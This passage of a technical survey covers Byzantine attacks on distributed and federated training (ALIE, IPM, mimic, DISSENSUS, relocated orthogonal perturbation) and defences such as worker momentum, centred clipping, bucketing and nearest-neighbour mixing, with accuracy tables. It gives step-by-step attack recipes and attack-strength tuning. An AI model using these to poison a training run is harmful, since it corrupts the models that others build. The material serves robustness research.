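ALIE is different, because it scales its shift to the spread of the honest messages. With momentum, an attacker that kept its old shift of 1σ would stand 4.4 spreads from the honest mean at β = 0.9, and 14 at β = 0.99. If it rescales the shift to the new spread, Krum accepts its messages as before, but they do less damage. In the example with 10,000 parameters, ALIE stalled training under Krum once the gradient's length had fallen to 10. With momentum, training would continue until the length had fallen to 2.3 at β = 0.9, or 0.7 at β = 0.99.

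The workers must do the averaging over time, before the server combines their messages. This order would make no difference if the server used a plain mean, but it matters with a median, because a median that is off by 0.3σ every round is still off by 0.3σ after the server averages its outputs.

### What experiments and proofs say about momentum

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault's 2021 conference paper, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reaches worker momentum by a different argument. They attribute the success of the two attacks to the defences' need for gradients with little noise relative to their length, and say that their method lowers this ratio although it raises the variance. The higher variance is consistent with the formula above if the workers add up past gradients without the factor 1 − β. At β = 0.9, the noise then grows by a factor of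 2.3 and the gradient by a factor of 10, so the ratio falls to 0.23 of its previous value.

The experiments covered 736 combinations of settings, with two attacks and six defences, and each was run five times. Whenever an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, adding momentum raised it again, and in more than 60% of those cases momentum recovered at least 20%.

Karimireddy and colleagues supply a proof. It covers smooth losses, workers that all draw on the same data, noise with bounded variance and any aggregation rule whose squared error is at most c·δ times the average squared distance between honest messages. For such a rule with worker momentum, the average squared length of the gradient over T rounds falls in proportion to

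σ · √((1/n + δ) / T)

and goes to zero whatever the Byzantine workers send. The proof works because 1 − β shrinks as the run gets longer, so the attackers' room closes. The price is more rounds: leaving out constants, training with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25 takes about six times as many rounds as training with none. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* combines the same momentum with a broader class of averaging rules.

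A high β also makes the running average lag further behind the current model, because more of the average comes from gradients of older versions. In the analysis by Malinovsky and colleagues, the error from this lag grows as η/(1 − β), where η is the step length, so a server using a higher β must take smaller steps to keep the error from growing.

Variance reduction is a second way to shrink the noise. In one version, each worker also computes the new batch's gradient at the previous model, and uses the difference between the two gradients to update its old average. Karimireddy and colleagues show that this speeds up convergence: halving the remaining gradient length takes about 8 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times for ordinary momentum. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues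 (2020) with the first use of variance reduction against Byzantine workers, and still cites ALIE and IPM as the reason a robust rule alone is not enough. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* combines variance reduction with compressed messages and also gets the faster rate.

All these results assume that every worker reports in every round. If 5 of 25 workers are Byzantine and the server picks 5 workers at random each round, Byzantine workers are a majority of those picked in about 4% of rounds, and no rule can help in those rounds. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) has the server use information from earlier rounds so that every aggregation includes an honest majority.

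### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also propose a new rule for the server. Centred clipping starts from a reference point v, normally the result of the previous round, and limits how far any message can pull away from it:

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ_i (m_i − v) · min(1, τ / ‖m_i − v‖)

The rule counts a message in full if it is within distance τ of v. Otherwise, it shortens the difference between the message and v to length τ. ClippedGossip applies the same idea on a network.

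The five numbers used earlier to illustrate the median were honest messages of 0.6, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a false one of −100. With v = 0.9 and τ = 0.5, their differences from v after clipping are −0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.5. These average −0.02, so the new value is 0.88, compared with an honest mean of 1.0. The false message can move the result by at most τ/n = 0.1, whatever its value.

The rule also has the advantage of discarding no workers. In one experiment without an attacker, 16 workers trained on MNIST digits with one image per batch, and each class had half as many images as the one before. The median and the geometric median treated gradients from rare digits as outliers, so they reached only 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common classes. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

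The guarantee for centred clipping is weak in numbers. It requires δ ≤ 0.1, and after l passes over the messages it bounds the squared error by

(9.7δ)ˡ · 3 · ‖v − m̄‖² + 4000 · δρ²

where m̄ is the honest mean and ρ the typical distance between two honest messages. At δ = 0.1 each pass is sure to remove only 3% of the initial error, and the last term allows an error 20 times as long as ρ. The experiments used 20% Byzantine workers for ALIE and 44% for IPM, both beyond what the theorem covers. Even so, centred clipping with momentum did best in almost all of them, and under these two attacks it came very close to training without attackers.

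The server also has to choose the clipping radius τ, and the right value depends on how much the honest workers' updates differ, which it cannot measure directly. Karimireddy and colleagues found that accuracy was stable for radii from 0.1 to 1,000 in runs without momentum. But in tests by Özfatura and colleagues, centred clipping tended to diverge at radii of 10 or more. With a radius of 0.1, β = 0.99 and different data at each worker, it failed to converge even when all workers were honest.

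### When the workers hold different data

Worker momentum averages out noise that changes from round to round. If two hospitals have different patients, their gradients differ in every round in the same way, and averaging over time leaves that difference in place. With ζ again the typical distance between a worker's true gradient and the mean of all of them, the spread of the honest messages becomes

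√( ζ² + σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β) )

where σ now stands for the length of a whole gradient's noise. If ζ is half of σ, the spread is 1.12σ without momentum, 0.55σ at β = 0.9 and 0.51σ at β = 0.99. It never falls below 0.5σ, so ALIE always has at least that much room.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested ALIE and IPM on MNIST with the data sorted by digit and divided among the honest workers. Both attacks were much stronger than with identically distributed data, and momentum alone did not stop them.

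### The mimic attack

The same paper shows that an attacker can exploit differences between workers' data without sending any message that looks false. In the mimic attack, all Byzantine workers choose one honest worker and copy its message in every round. A test that rejects the copies must also reject the original, whether it checks a single message or a worker's history.

Suppose 20 honest workers hold two kinds of data, so ten send +1 and ten send −1, and the honest mean is 0. Five Byzantine workers copy one of the +1 workers. The server now receives fifteen messages of +1 and ten of −1, so the median is +1 in every round, while the plain mean is only 0.2.

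It matters which worker the attackers copy. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* describes one method, where the attackers find the direction in which the honest gradients differ most and copy the worker farthest along it.

The next table gives the test accuracies (%) that Karimireddy and colleagues measured on MNIST when each worker held different data. The first two columns come from a run without attackers in which some digits were much rarer than others. In the last two columns, 5 of 25 workers ran the mimic attack on balanced data. "Buckets" refers to the remedy described next.

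| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets | Mimic | Mimic, buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

When all workers drew on the same data, every rule stayed above 90% accuracy under the mimic attack. The attack hurts rules that pick a typical message, because no single message is typical when workers hold different data. It hardly affects the plain mean, but any one worker could ruin the mean with a different attack.

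### Bucketing

Bucketing mixes the messages before aggregation. The server randomly shuffles the workers, groups them into buckets of s, averages the messages in each bucket and applies its usual aggregation rule to the averages. The variance between honest buckets is s times smaller than between honest messages, but one Byzantine worker corrupts a whole bucket, so the share of corrupted inputs to the rule can grow up to s times.

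In the example with +1 and −1, grouping messages into buckets of two gives 13 inputs. Most of these average either a +1 with a −1 or two equal values. The median of the 13 inputs is 0, the correct answer, in about 98% of rounds.

Mixing can raise the share of bad inputs, which limits the bucket size s. With 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, buckets of two can leave 5 bad inputs out of 13, or 38%. Buckets of three can leave 5 out of 9, a majority. The theorem for bucketing requires the share after mixing to stay below a half for the median and the geometric median, and below a quarter for Krum, so it does not cover Krum's results in the table. For the median, the error bound also grows with the number of parameters, which makes the bound nearly useless for a large model. The paper suggests that this may be due to its way of measuring the noise rather than to the rule itself, since the median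 often did better than Krum in practice.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* argues that random buckets make the defence depend partly on chance, and proposes nearest-neighbour mixing instead. The server replaces each message x_i with the average of the n − b messages closest to it, including x_i itself, then applies its aggregation rule to the n averages. At least n − 2b of the messages in each average are honest, even when x_i is Byzantine.

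In the same example, each average covers 20 messages. For a +1 message, these are fifteen +1s and five −1s, which average to 0.5. For a −1 message, they are ten −1s and ten +1s, which average to 0. The median of these averages is 0.5, which is better than +1 but worse than the result with buckets.

Nearest-neighbour mixing performed better in the paper's own tests. These used MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them Byzantine. The data differed greatly between workers, and all runs used momentum with β = 0.9. The attacker tuned the strengths of ALIE and IPM. The table gives the best accuracy during training, in per cent. Its last column shows the worst result across five attacks: ALIE, IPM, label flipping, sign flipping and mimic. Training without attackers reached 98.0%.

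| Rule | Mixing | ALIE | IPM | Worst of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | none | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| Krum | buckets | 44.8 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Krum | nearest neighbours | 78.3 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | none | 92.0 | 65.6 | 57.9 |
| Geometric median | buckets | 39.8 | 44.7 | 39.8 |
| Geometric median | nearest neighbours | 81.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| Trimmed mean | none | 76.2 | 70.0 | 27.5 |
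| Trimmed mean | buckets | 55.9 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Trimmed mean | nearest neighbours | 79.0 | 79.9 | 79.0 |

Krum's first row again shows that momentum alone helps little when workers' data differ. Bucketing made the geometric median much worse under ALIE, cutting its accuracy from 92.0% to 39.8%. Buckets of two turn 17 messages into 9 inputs, and 4 Byzantine workers can corrupt 4 of them.

The theory behind nearest-neighbour mixing explains less of this than it seems to. The paper measures a rule by its robustness coefficient κ, the same kind of worst-case ratio as κ* earlier, and proves that mixing turns κ into at most

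κ' = (8b / (n − b)) · (κ + 1)

This is smaller than κ only if the first factor is below 1, so fewer than one worker in nine can be Byzantine. In the tests, nearly one in four workers was Byzantine. κ' does improve on κ when few workers are Byzantine. If 1% are, κ' is at most 0.08·(κ + 1), whatever rule the server uses.

### The error floor

Mixing reduces the harm caused by differences between workers' data, but cannot remove it. Suppose nine of ten workers have data for which the best value of a parameter is 0, and the tenth reports a best value of 1 in every round. The right answer is 0 if the tenth worker is Byzantine, and 0.1 if it is honest but has unusual data. The server receives the same messages in both cases in every round, so memory doesn't help, and its answer must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them.

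Karimireddy and colleagues turn this into a theorem: for any method, some set of workers exists for which the squared length of the true gradient at the end is at least of the order of

δ · ζ²

They also prove that momentum with a suitable rule, such as the geometric median after bucketing, reaches that order. *Fixing by Mixing* also reaches it, using full gradients and without the randomness that buckets add. On a network, the floor proved for ClippedGossip was larger by a factor of 1/γ², where γ is the spectral gap.

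For training on full gradients, *Fixing by Mixing* proves an error floor of at most 4κζ², where κ is at least b/(n − 2b). A worker training alone would end at about ζ², as in the earlier comparison for ClippedGossip. Even with the best possible rule, the guarantee therefore improves on training alone only when fewer than one worker in six is Byzantine. This is a worst-case bound, and actual training can do much better.

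Models large enough to fit every worker's data are an exception. Every worker's gradient is then zero at the best parameters, so the differences between the gradients vanish as training proceeds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove full convergence if the squared differences are at most B² times the squared length of the true gradient and B² is below 1/(60cδ). With the c of 4,000 from the proof for centred clipping and δ = 0.1, the workers' gradients could differ by only about 0.6% of the true gradient's length. Real workers would rarely meet that condition.

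In results from November 2026, Malinovsky and colleagues add worker momentum and a robust aggregation rule to the Muon optimizer. They find that momentum reduces the part of the Byzantine error caused by noise but not the part caused by differences between workers' data, so an error floor remains. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 8 of 25 workers running IPM, accuracy was 90.1% with similar data across workers, 86.9% with moderately different data and 69.1% with very different data.

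### Which attacks these defences answer

The proofs hold for any messages from a fixed group of Byzantine workers, including those sent in ALIE and IPM attacks, as long as the assumptions in the last column are met.

| Defence | What it does to ALIE and IPM | What researchers have proved | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker momentum with a robust rule | shrinks the noise they hide in | full convergence | same data at all workers, fixed Byzantine group |
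| Centred clipping | limits each worker's pull to τ/n | error of order δρ² | δ ≤ 0.1, τ suited to the honest spread |
| Bucketing with momentum | shrinks noise and data differences | floor of order δζ² | δ·s below the rule's limit |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing with momentum | the same, without random groups | floor of order δζ² | b known, clearly below n/2 |

None of the four defences works against DISSENSUS, which needs a network without a server. Worker momentum can be used in such a network, and He and colleagues use it in their theorem for ClippedGossip, but it barely slows the growth of the disagreement that DISSENSUS sustains. At ε = 1 without momentum, the disagreement grows in 100 rounds to 10 times what one round adds. Momentum at β = 0.9 lowers this only to 9.3 times, because each noisy gradient still enters the model almost in full, spread over several rounds. Any limit on DISSENSUS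 has to come from how workers treat their neighbours' models.

### Attacks aimed at the defences' memory

When a defence relies on past rounds, an attacker can predict part of what it will do. Özfatura and colleagues noticed that centred clipping measures each message's distance from the previous round's result, while ALIE and IPM place their messages relative to the current honest mean. Clipping therefore weakens them, as it weakens attacks on a network that start from the honest average. An attacker avoids this by starting from the same reference point as the defence.

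Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP), works as follows:

1. Take a vector with 1 in every coordinate.
2. Remove the part of it that points along the previous result v, so that the rest is perpendicular to v, and scale the rest to length 1.
3. Add z times this vector to v, and have every Byzantine worker send the sum.

The tests used z = 1, which puts the message at distance 1 from v, so a clipping radius of 1 does not change it. The attacker's push points in nearly the same direction every round because v changes slowly. Momentum at the honest workers makes v steadier, which helps the attacker. Once the push gets through, it also shifts v, the reference for the next round.

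Özfatura and colleagues assume an omniscient attacker, but this attack needs little of that knowledge. The server sends out its model every round, so the attacker can compute v, the difference between two successive models divided by the learning rate. In the tests, the vector in step 2 was perpendicular to a mixture of 90% v and 10% current honest mean. An attacker that used v alone would not need to see any honest messages.

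Checking directions would not catch the attack either. With a clipping radius of 0.1 and β = 0.9, the false messages had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the previous result, compared with only 0.20 for the honest average, so a filter on angles would have removed the honest workers first.

The experiments used 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine. With identically distributed data and β = 0.99, which the designers of centred clipping recommend, ROP cut accuracy by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100. The cut was only 5 to 7% on Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of small clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10 with different data at each worker, the trimmed mean with β = 0.99 lost less accuracy than centred clipping, but still lost 35%.

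In response, the same paper proposes sequential centred clipping. The server ranks the workers by how well their messages align with v and forms buckets that each contain one worker from every part of the ranking. It then clips the bucket averages one after another, using each result as the reference for the next, so attackers cannot know which reference will be used for their messages. With β = 0.9, accuracy under every attack tested was close to the accuracy without attackers. The paper gives no proof, and its tests used ROP as designed for ordinary centred clipping. An attacker who knew about the buckets could change its message, and the first bucket still uses the old, predictable v.

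Later attacks have also used history or features of honest gradients that the defences don't account for. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), which considers centred clipping among other defences, describes a 2023 attack that predicts the next global model from past ones and steers training towards a model the attacker chooses. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that exploits skew in the honest gradients. Skew alone makes the median differ from the mean. In the earlier example with density 3/x⁴, the mean is 1.5 but the median is 1.26, even with unlimited honest workers.

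Malinovsky and colleagues tested a defence that combined worker momentum at β = 0.9, buckets of two and the geometric median, with 20 honest workers and 5 Byzantine ones training on CIFAR-10. The attacker ran four candidate messages through the current defence before choosing which to send. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5%. With a plain mean in place of the geometric median, the same attack reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 10.0%, the level of random guessing. Accuracy under attack was therefore 26.5 points higher with the geometric median, even though the attacker had tuned its choice against that rule and not against the mean. Under the milder attacks in the same paper, the plain mean after bucketing did at least as well as the geometric median.

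## Experiments that run the attacks side by side

The accuracy a model loses under attack depends on the defence, the data and the attack strength, as well as the type of attack. A comparison of attacks has to hold the first three fixed, and the settings chosen can change which attack looks most harmful.

### Four attacks on two linked groups

In a 2024 preprint, Gaucher and colleagues ran ALIE, IPM, DISSENSUS and their own attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, on the network described earlier, which has two linked groups of 13 honest workers. Each of these workers had 6 Byzantine neighbours. The workers trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 200 rounds, with somewhat different mixes of digits at each worker.

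The experiments tested nearest-neighbour averaging, CG+ and ClippedGossip with a practical clipping radius as defences. All three withstood the attacks that do not use the network's topology. The two clipping rules, CG+ and ClippedGossip, struggled against ALIE at first and then recovered, which fits with ALIE's perturbation shrinking as the workers' models become more alike. The Spectral Heterogeneity attack stopped the model from learning at all under nearest-neighbour averaging, but the clipping rules withstood it.

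A simplified case shows why. Suppose every worker in group A holds the model −1 and every worker in group B holds +1. A worker in group A sees 12 models equal to its own and 8 models at distance 2 in group B's direction. Its 6 Byzantine neighbours send models at distance 1.99 in the opposite direction. Nearest-neighbour averaging drops the six farthest models, all from group B. The remaining differences add up to 2 × 2 − 6 × 1.99 = −7.94, so the worker moves away from group B. With CG+ the sum is 8 × 2 − 6 × 1.99 = +4.06, so the groups still approach each other.

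The test was hard because each worker had six Byzantine neighbours. The limit for any rule on this network is seven, and nearest-neighbour averaging has a guarantee for only one.

Gaucher and colleagues' 2025 version divides the digits more unevenly, runs for 300 rounds and varies the number of Byzantine neighbours from 1 to 11. It replaces CG+ with CS+ and adds IOS, a rule that removes outlying models one at a time. Spectral Heterogeneity disrupted ClippedGossip, nearest-neighbour averaging and IOS more than DISSENSUS or ALIE did, while CS+ held up well. Gaucher and colleagues attribute the attack's success partly to the task, because MNIST is easy to learn and the connections between workers are therefore the main limit on robustness. On a harder task, an attack on the gradients might be more effective.

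Another experiment used CIFAR-10, with 16 honest workers in two groups and 5,000 training rounds. The paper gives the number of Byzantine neighbours as 1 in one place and 3 in another. CS+ has a guarantee on that network for up to 2, so the guarantee covers only the first figure. Under Spectral Heterogeneity and DISSENSUS, changes in the training loss did not always show up in test accuracy, so a study that reports only one of these measures can miss part of the damage. Each training setting used a single random seed.

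Studies can also use the same name for different versions of a defence. Gaucher and colleagues' formula for the ClippedGossip radius divides by the Byzantine weight, a factor missing from the rule of thumb given by He and colleagues, who designed the defence. Gaucher and colleagues' results therefore apply to a looser rule than the one the designers tested.

### Why a fixed strength misleads

In the two-group case, the Byzantine workers chose a distance of 1.99. The next table shows what happens if they choose 2.01 instead. A positive sum moves the worker towards the other group. Without an attack, the sum would be 16.

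| Distance of the false models | Nearest-neighbour averaging | CS+ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | +16 | +4 |
| 1.99 | −7.94 | +3.98 |

At a distance of 2.01, nearest-neighbour averaging drops exactly the six false models and looks perfect. A 1% change in the distance makes it worse than CS+. The change barely affects CS+, which keeps every difference and only shortens the long ones. An experiment with one fixed attack strength could therefore rank either defence first.

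Gaucher and colleagues avoid this by searching separately for each honest worker and keeping the attack strength that maximizes the squared distance between the defence's output and the true sum of the honest differences. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, the attackers similarly look at the honest models a worker has just received and at that worker's aggregation rule before computing their messages.

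The search measures only the error of a single exchange, but two errors of equal length can do very different damage over many exchanges, as DISSENSUS and Spectral Heterogeneity did in the earlier example with six workers.

### How much the original recipes leave unused

Min-Max and Min-Sum, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed in 2021, set the strength from the honest gradients alone, without a copy of the server's rule. Both send

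g_false = μ + γ · a

where a is a direction of length 1, for example that of −μ or −σ. Min-Max takes the largest γ for which the false message is no farther from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other. Min-Sum takes the largest γ for which the message's squared distances to all honest gradients add up to no more than the largest such total for an honest gradient.

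In a large model, the false message lies √(r² + γ²) from each honest gradient, and honest gradients lie √2·r from each other, so Min-Max allows γ up to r. Min-Sum allows almost the same maximum when there are many workers. Along −σ, γ = r corresponds to ALIE with z = 1.

In the earlier example of 2,500 workers, 500 of them Byzantine, the corrected ALIE formula gives z = 0.32, about a third of what Min-Max allows. The next table gives the calculated shift of each rule's output for normally distributed noise. The trimmed mean cuts 500 values from each end.

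| Rule | ALIE formula (z = 0.32) | Min-Max (z = 1) | Largest possible with a uniform shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.06σ | 0.2σ | no limit |
| Median | 0.32σ | 0.32σ | 0.32σ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.11σ | 0.31σ | 0.42σ |
| Krum | 0.32σ | 1σ | 1.3σ |

The z given by the ALIE formula produces the largest possible shift against the median, the rule the formula was derived for. Against the trimmed mean and Krum, it produces at most a third of the possible shift. A study that used this z would find the trimmed mean much safer than the median, but with a tuned z the trimmed mean is slightly worse.

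IPM uses even less of the distance that Min-Max allows. In the direction −μ, Min-Max lets ε grow until (1 + ε)·‖μ‖ = r. In the example, r = 10·‖μ‖, so ε can be as large as 9, but the common choice of 0.1 uses a distance of only 1.1·‖μ‖. With ε = 9, Krum would return −9·μ instead of −0.1·μ, and the median would return about −2.2·μ. This unused distance disappears early in training. If the noise is only as long as the gradient, Min-Max allows only ε = 0, and the message is a vector of zeros.

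### How one change in a defence reorders the attacks

*Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) compares ALIE, IPM and sign flipping in a system where workers exchange two vectors, the model and a tracker, which is a worker's estimate of the average gradient of all workers. In each round, a worker averages its neighbours' trackers and adds the change in its own gradient. Without attackers, this keeps the average tracker equal to the average gradient.

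The defence clips every received vector to within a distance of 1.5 of the worker's own. It also uses each link with a probability that falls as the neighbour's model and tracker move away from the worker's. One variant adds a leak, so each worker discards a tenth of its old tracker every round.

The experiment had 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, on a random network where each worker had 4 links. The workers trained a linear classifier on MNIST, and each had very different data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

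| Defence | Sign flipping | ALIE | IPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| Clipping and link dropout | 86.5 | 5.9 | 84.2 |
| The same with a leak | 86.9 | 88.3 | 86.7 |

Without the leak, ALIE does by far the most damage and leaves the model's accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. With the leak, it does the least damage of the three attacks. The gaps in the first and last rows are at most two points, so only the collapse in the middle row is clear evidence of a difference between the attacks.

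The collapse comes from the tracker. If the false messages add 0.1 to the average tracker in every round, the error reaches 10 after 100 rounds, because nothing in the ordinary update removes it. With a leak of 10%, the error settles at 0.9, where the leak removes as much each round as the attackers add. Clipping limits how much error enters per round, but without the leak the total can keep growing.

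Link dropout did not help against ALIE. Honest workers used their links to Byzantine neighbours 33% of the time and their links to each other only 21% of the time. Distance tests favour ALIE for the same reason Krum does. Under sign flipping, honest workers used Byzantine links 2.6% of the time and honest links 13% of the time. Under IPM, they used Byzantine links less than 0.4% of the time.

IPM is exposed in a network, even though Krum has great difficulty detecting it late in training, because workers in a network exchange models as well as gradients. A reversed model is far from the other workers' models even when those nearly agree.

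Which attack does more harm also depends on the defense when training uses a central server. In the *Fixing by Mixing* tests, IPM harmed the geometric median more than ALIE did, but ALIE did more harm when the server first averaged messages in buckets of two.

### Whose accuracy an experiment reports

Average accuracy across a network can hide one worker's failure. If 19 workers reach 95% accuracy and one is stuck at 10%, the average is still 90.75%.

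*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* reports results for the worst-performing honest worker separately. In its method, each worker requests models from a few randomly chosen workers in every round and combines them with nearest-neighbour mixing and a trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, with 20 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, and 6 requests per round, accuracy came close to 75% under sign flipping, IPM and ALIE. Requesting models from all 19 other workers did not improve accuracy.

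The paper then compares its random requests with CS+, ClippedGossip and nearest-neighbour averaging on fixed networks that carry the same traffic. Random requests did better under ALIE and DISSENSUS, especially with few links, and consistently improved the worst worker's results. One reason may be that workers on a fixed network keep the same neighbours for the whole run. By a rough calculation, with 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and 15 random links each, about four honest workers would have four or more Byzantine neighbours in every round. With random requests, each worker draws that many in about 4% of rounds.

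The comparison also put the fixed-network rules at a disadvantage. These rules need a limit f on the number of Byzantine neighbours, which the experimenters set to the largest number that a worker would meet through random requests. For 100 workers and 15 requests, f is 7, so CS+ would clip at the 14th largest of about 15 differences and use very little of what its neighbours send. Its guarantee would need λ₂ above 28, which is impossible in a network with about 15 links per worker.

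Even that setting assumes that the attackers are placed at random. If they could choose their positions, f would have to be the total number of Byzantine workers, here 10. CS+ would then need the 20th largest of only 15 differences, so it would ignore its neighbours entirely. Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiments with chosen positions, described earlier, suggest that random placement can hide much of the damage.

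### IPM on an unprotected network

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, tested IPM alongside two attacks other than ALIE and DISSENSUS. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 150 workers that all held the same kind of data. Each pair of workers was linked with 50% probability, and 30 workers were Byzantine. For IPM, the Byzantine workers replaced their gradients with the negative of the honest workers' mean gradient, so ε was 1.

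With plain gossip, accuracy fell to 10.4% on MNIST and 10.0% on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, an attack with random noise in the gradients reduced accuracy to 37.3%, and one with corrupted training images reduced it to 65.0%. These two figures were measured on the average of the honest models.

A plain average on a server would withstand the same IPM attack, because it keeps 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the honest gradient. A network would also withstand it if the Byzantine workers averaged their neighbours' models as honest workers do. But they could instead ignore their neighbours and move their own models uphill by η·g in every round, where g is the honest gradient. The gap between the false and honest models would then grow until the false models pulled each honest worker uphill by 2η·g per round, twice the length of its own downhill step. While g stays constant, the honest models would end up climbing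 as fast as the false ones, however little weight the honest workers gave to the false models. The reported collapse fits this second case better.

In the defended runs, the measured accuracy depends heavily on which models are averaged. Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of the average of all 150 models and of the average of the honest ones. These are the MNIST results under IPM.

| Defence | Average of all models | Average of honest models |
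|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| UBAR (keeps near models with low loss) | 25.1% | 93.0% |
| IOS | 9.8% | 10.9% |
| BALANCE | 8.5% | 97.2% |

BALANCE looks useless in one column and nearly perfect in the other. The column for honest workers is the one that matters, since nobody needs the attackers' models. Neither column shows the worst worker's result.

Zhang and colleagues' own method reached 97.3% to 97.6% by identifying Byzantine neighbours and cutting their links. Each worker sends two gradients computed on separate halves of a sample. Its neighbours subtract a robust average from each gradient and take the inner product of the two remainders. An honest worker's remainders are independent noise, so their inner product scatters around zero. If a worker sends two false gradients with the same error, the inner product is large and positive.

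If this test weighted all parameters equally, honest scores in the earlier example with 10,000 parameters would have a standard deviation of about 1. ALIE with z = 1 would score about 100 and IPM with ε = 1 about 4, which suggests the test would catch both. IPM with ε = 0.1 would score only 1.2, too low to distinguish from an honest score. The reported experiments did not include ALIE, and IPM had a strength of 1 by default. The check also ran only once, after 30 rounds in the IPM experiments, when gradients are still large. An attacker who behaved honestly until then would pass, and Zhang and colleagues leave attackers who change their behaviour as an open question.

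Near-perfect detection may not ensure high accuracy either. On MNIST under IPM, with 10% of the workers Byzantine, one version of the method caught 99.7% of them but reached only 78.9% accuracy. With 20% Byzantine, it caught all of them and reached 97.6%. Each experiment ran five times, and one complete failure in five would produce roughly the 78.9% figure.

### Language models and open training runs

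These comparisons use small image datasets, and none trains a language model. Training runs open to outside participants meet only some of the attacks' assumptions.

- **Noise.** The gradient noise that Aach and colleagues measured late in language-model training leaves ample room for IPM and ALIE, but the room shrinks if participants train for many steps before sending anything. Over 30 steps with a steady gradient, a noise-to-gradient ratio of 10 falls to about 1.8, and the largest ε that gets past Krum falls from 11.9 to 1.4 when a fifth of the workers are Byzantine.
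- **Data.** If all participants draw on one public body of text, ALIE's assumption of similar data holds, but the heavy tails of language gradients make the normal table a poor guide to z.
- **Identity.** Attackers who can return under new names weaken worker momentum.
- **Network.** DISSENSUS has nothing to act on if every participant applies the same combined update.

Most of the experiments above have no check like the validator in Lidin and colleagues' run, which tests whether contributions lower the loss. Rescaling every contribution to the usual length would make IPM easier for such a check to detect, because it would lengthen the reversed gradient. ALIE with balanced signs would pass until the accumulated drift made its inner product with the true gradient negative.

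### Which attack did most harm in which setting

The next table lists the most harmful attack in each test, leaving out sign flipping and other attacks that this report doesn't compare. DISSENSUS is not the most harmful in any of them. The tests that include it run on networks, and in Gaucher and colleagues' tests Spectral Heterogeneity did more harm than DISSENSUS.

| Setting | Defence | Most harmful attack | Evidence |
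|---|---|---|---|
| Server, 2 of 10 workers Byzantine | Krum | IPM, ε = 1 | 10.0% accuracy, against 51.2% under ALIE |
| Server, very different data, momentum | Krum | ALIE and IPM about equal | 10.2% and 10.3% |
| Server, very different data, momentum | Geometric median | IPM | 65.6%, against 92.0% under ALIE |
| Server, very different data, momentum | Geometric median after bucketing | ALIE | 39.8%, against 44.7% under IPM |
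| Network, similar data, noisy gradients | None | IPM, ε = 1 | 10.4%; ALIE and DISSENSUS not tested |
| Network, very different data, gradient tracking | Trimmed mean | ALIE, by a small margin | 84.0%, against 84.6% under IPM |
| Network, very different data, gradient tracking | Clipping and link dropout | ALIE | 5.9%, against 84.2% under IPM |
| Network, very different data, gradient tracking | The same with a leak | IPM, by a small margin | 86.7%, against 88.3% under ALIE |
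| Two linked groups, different data, momentum | Nearest-neighbour averaging, ClippedGossip or IOS | Spectral Heterogeneity | more disruption than under DISSENSUS or ALIE |
| Two linked groups, different data, momentum | CS+ | none clearly | held up well under all four attacks |
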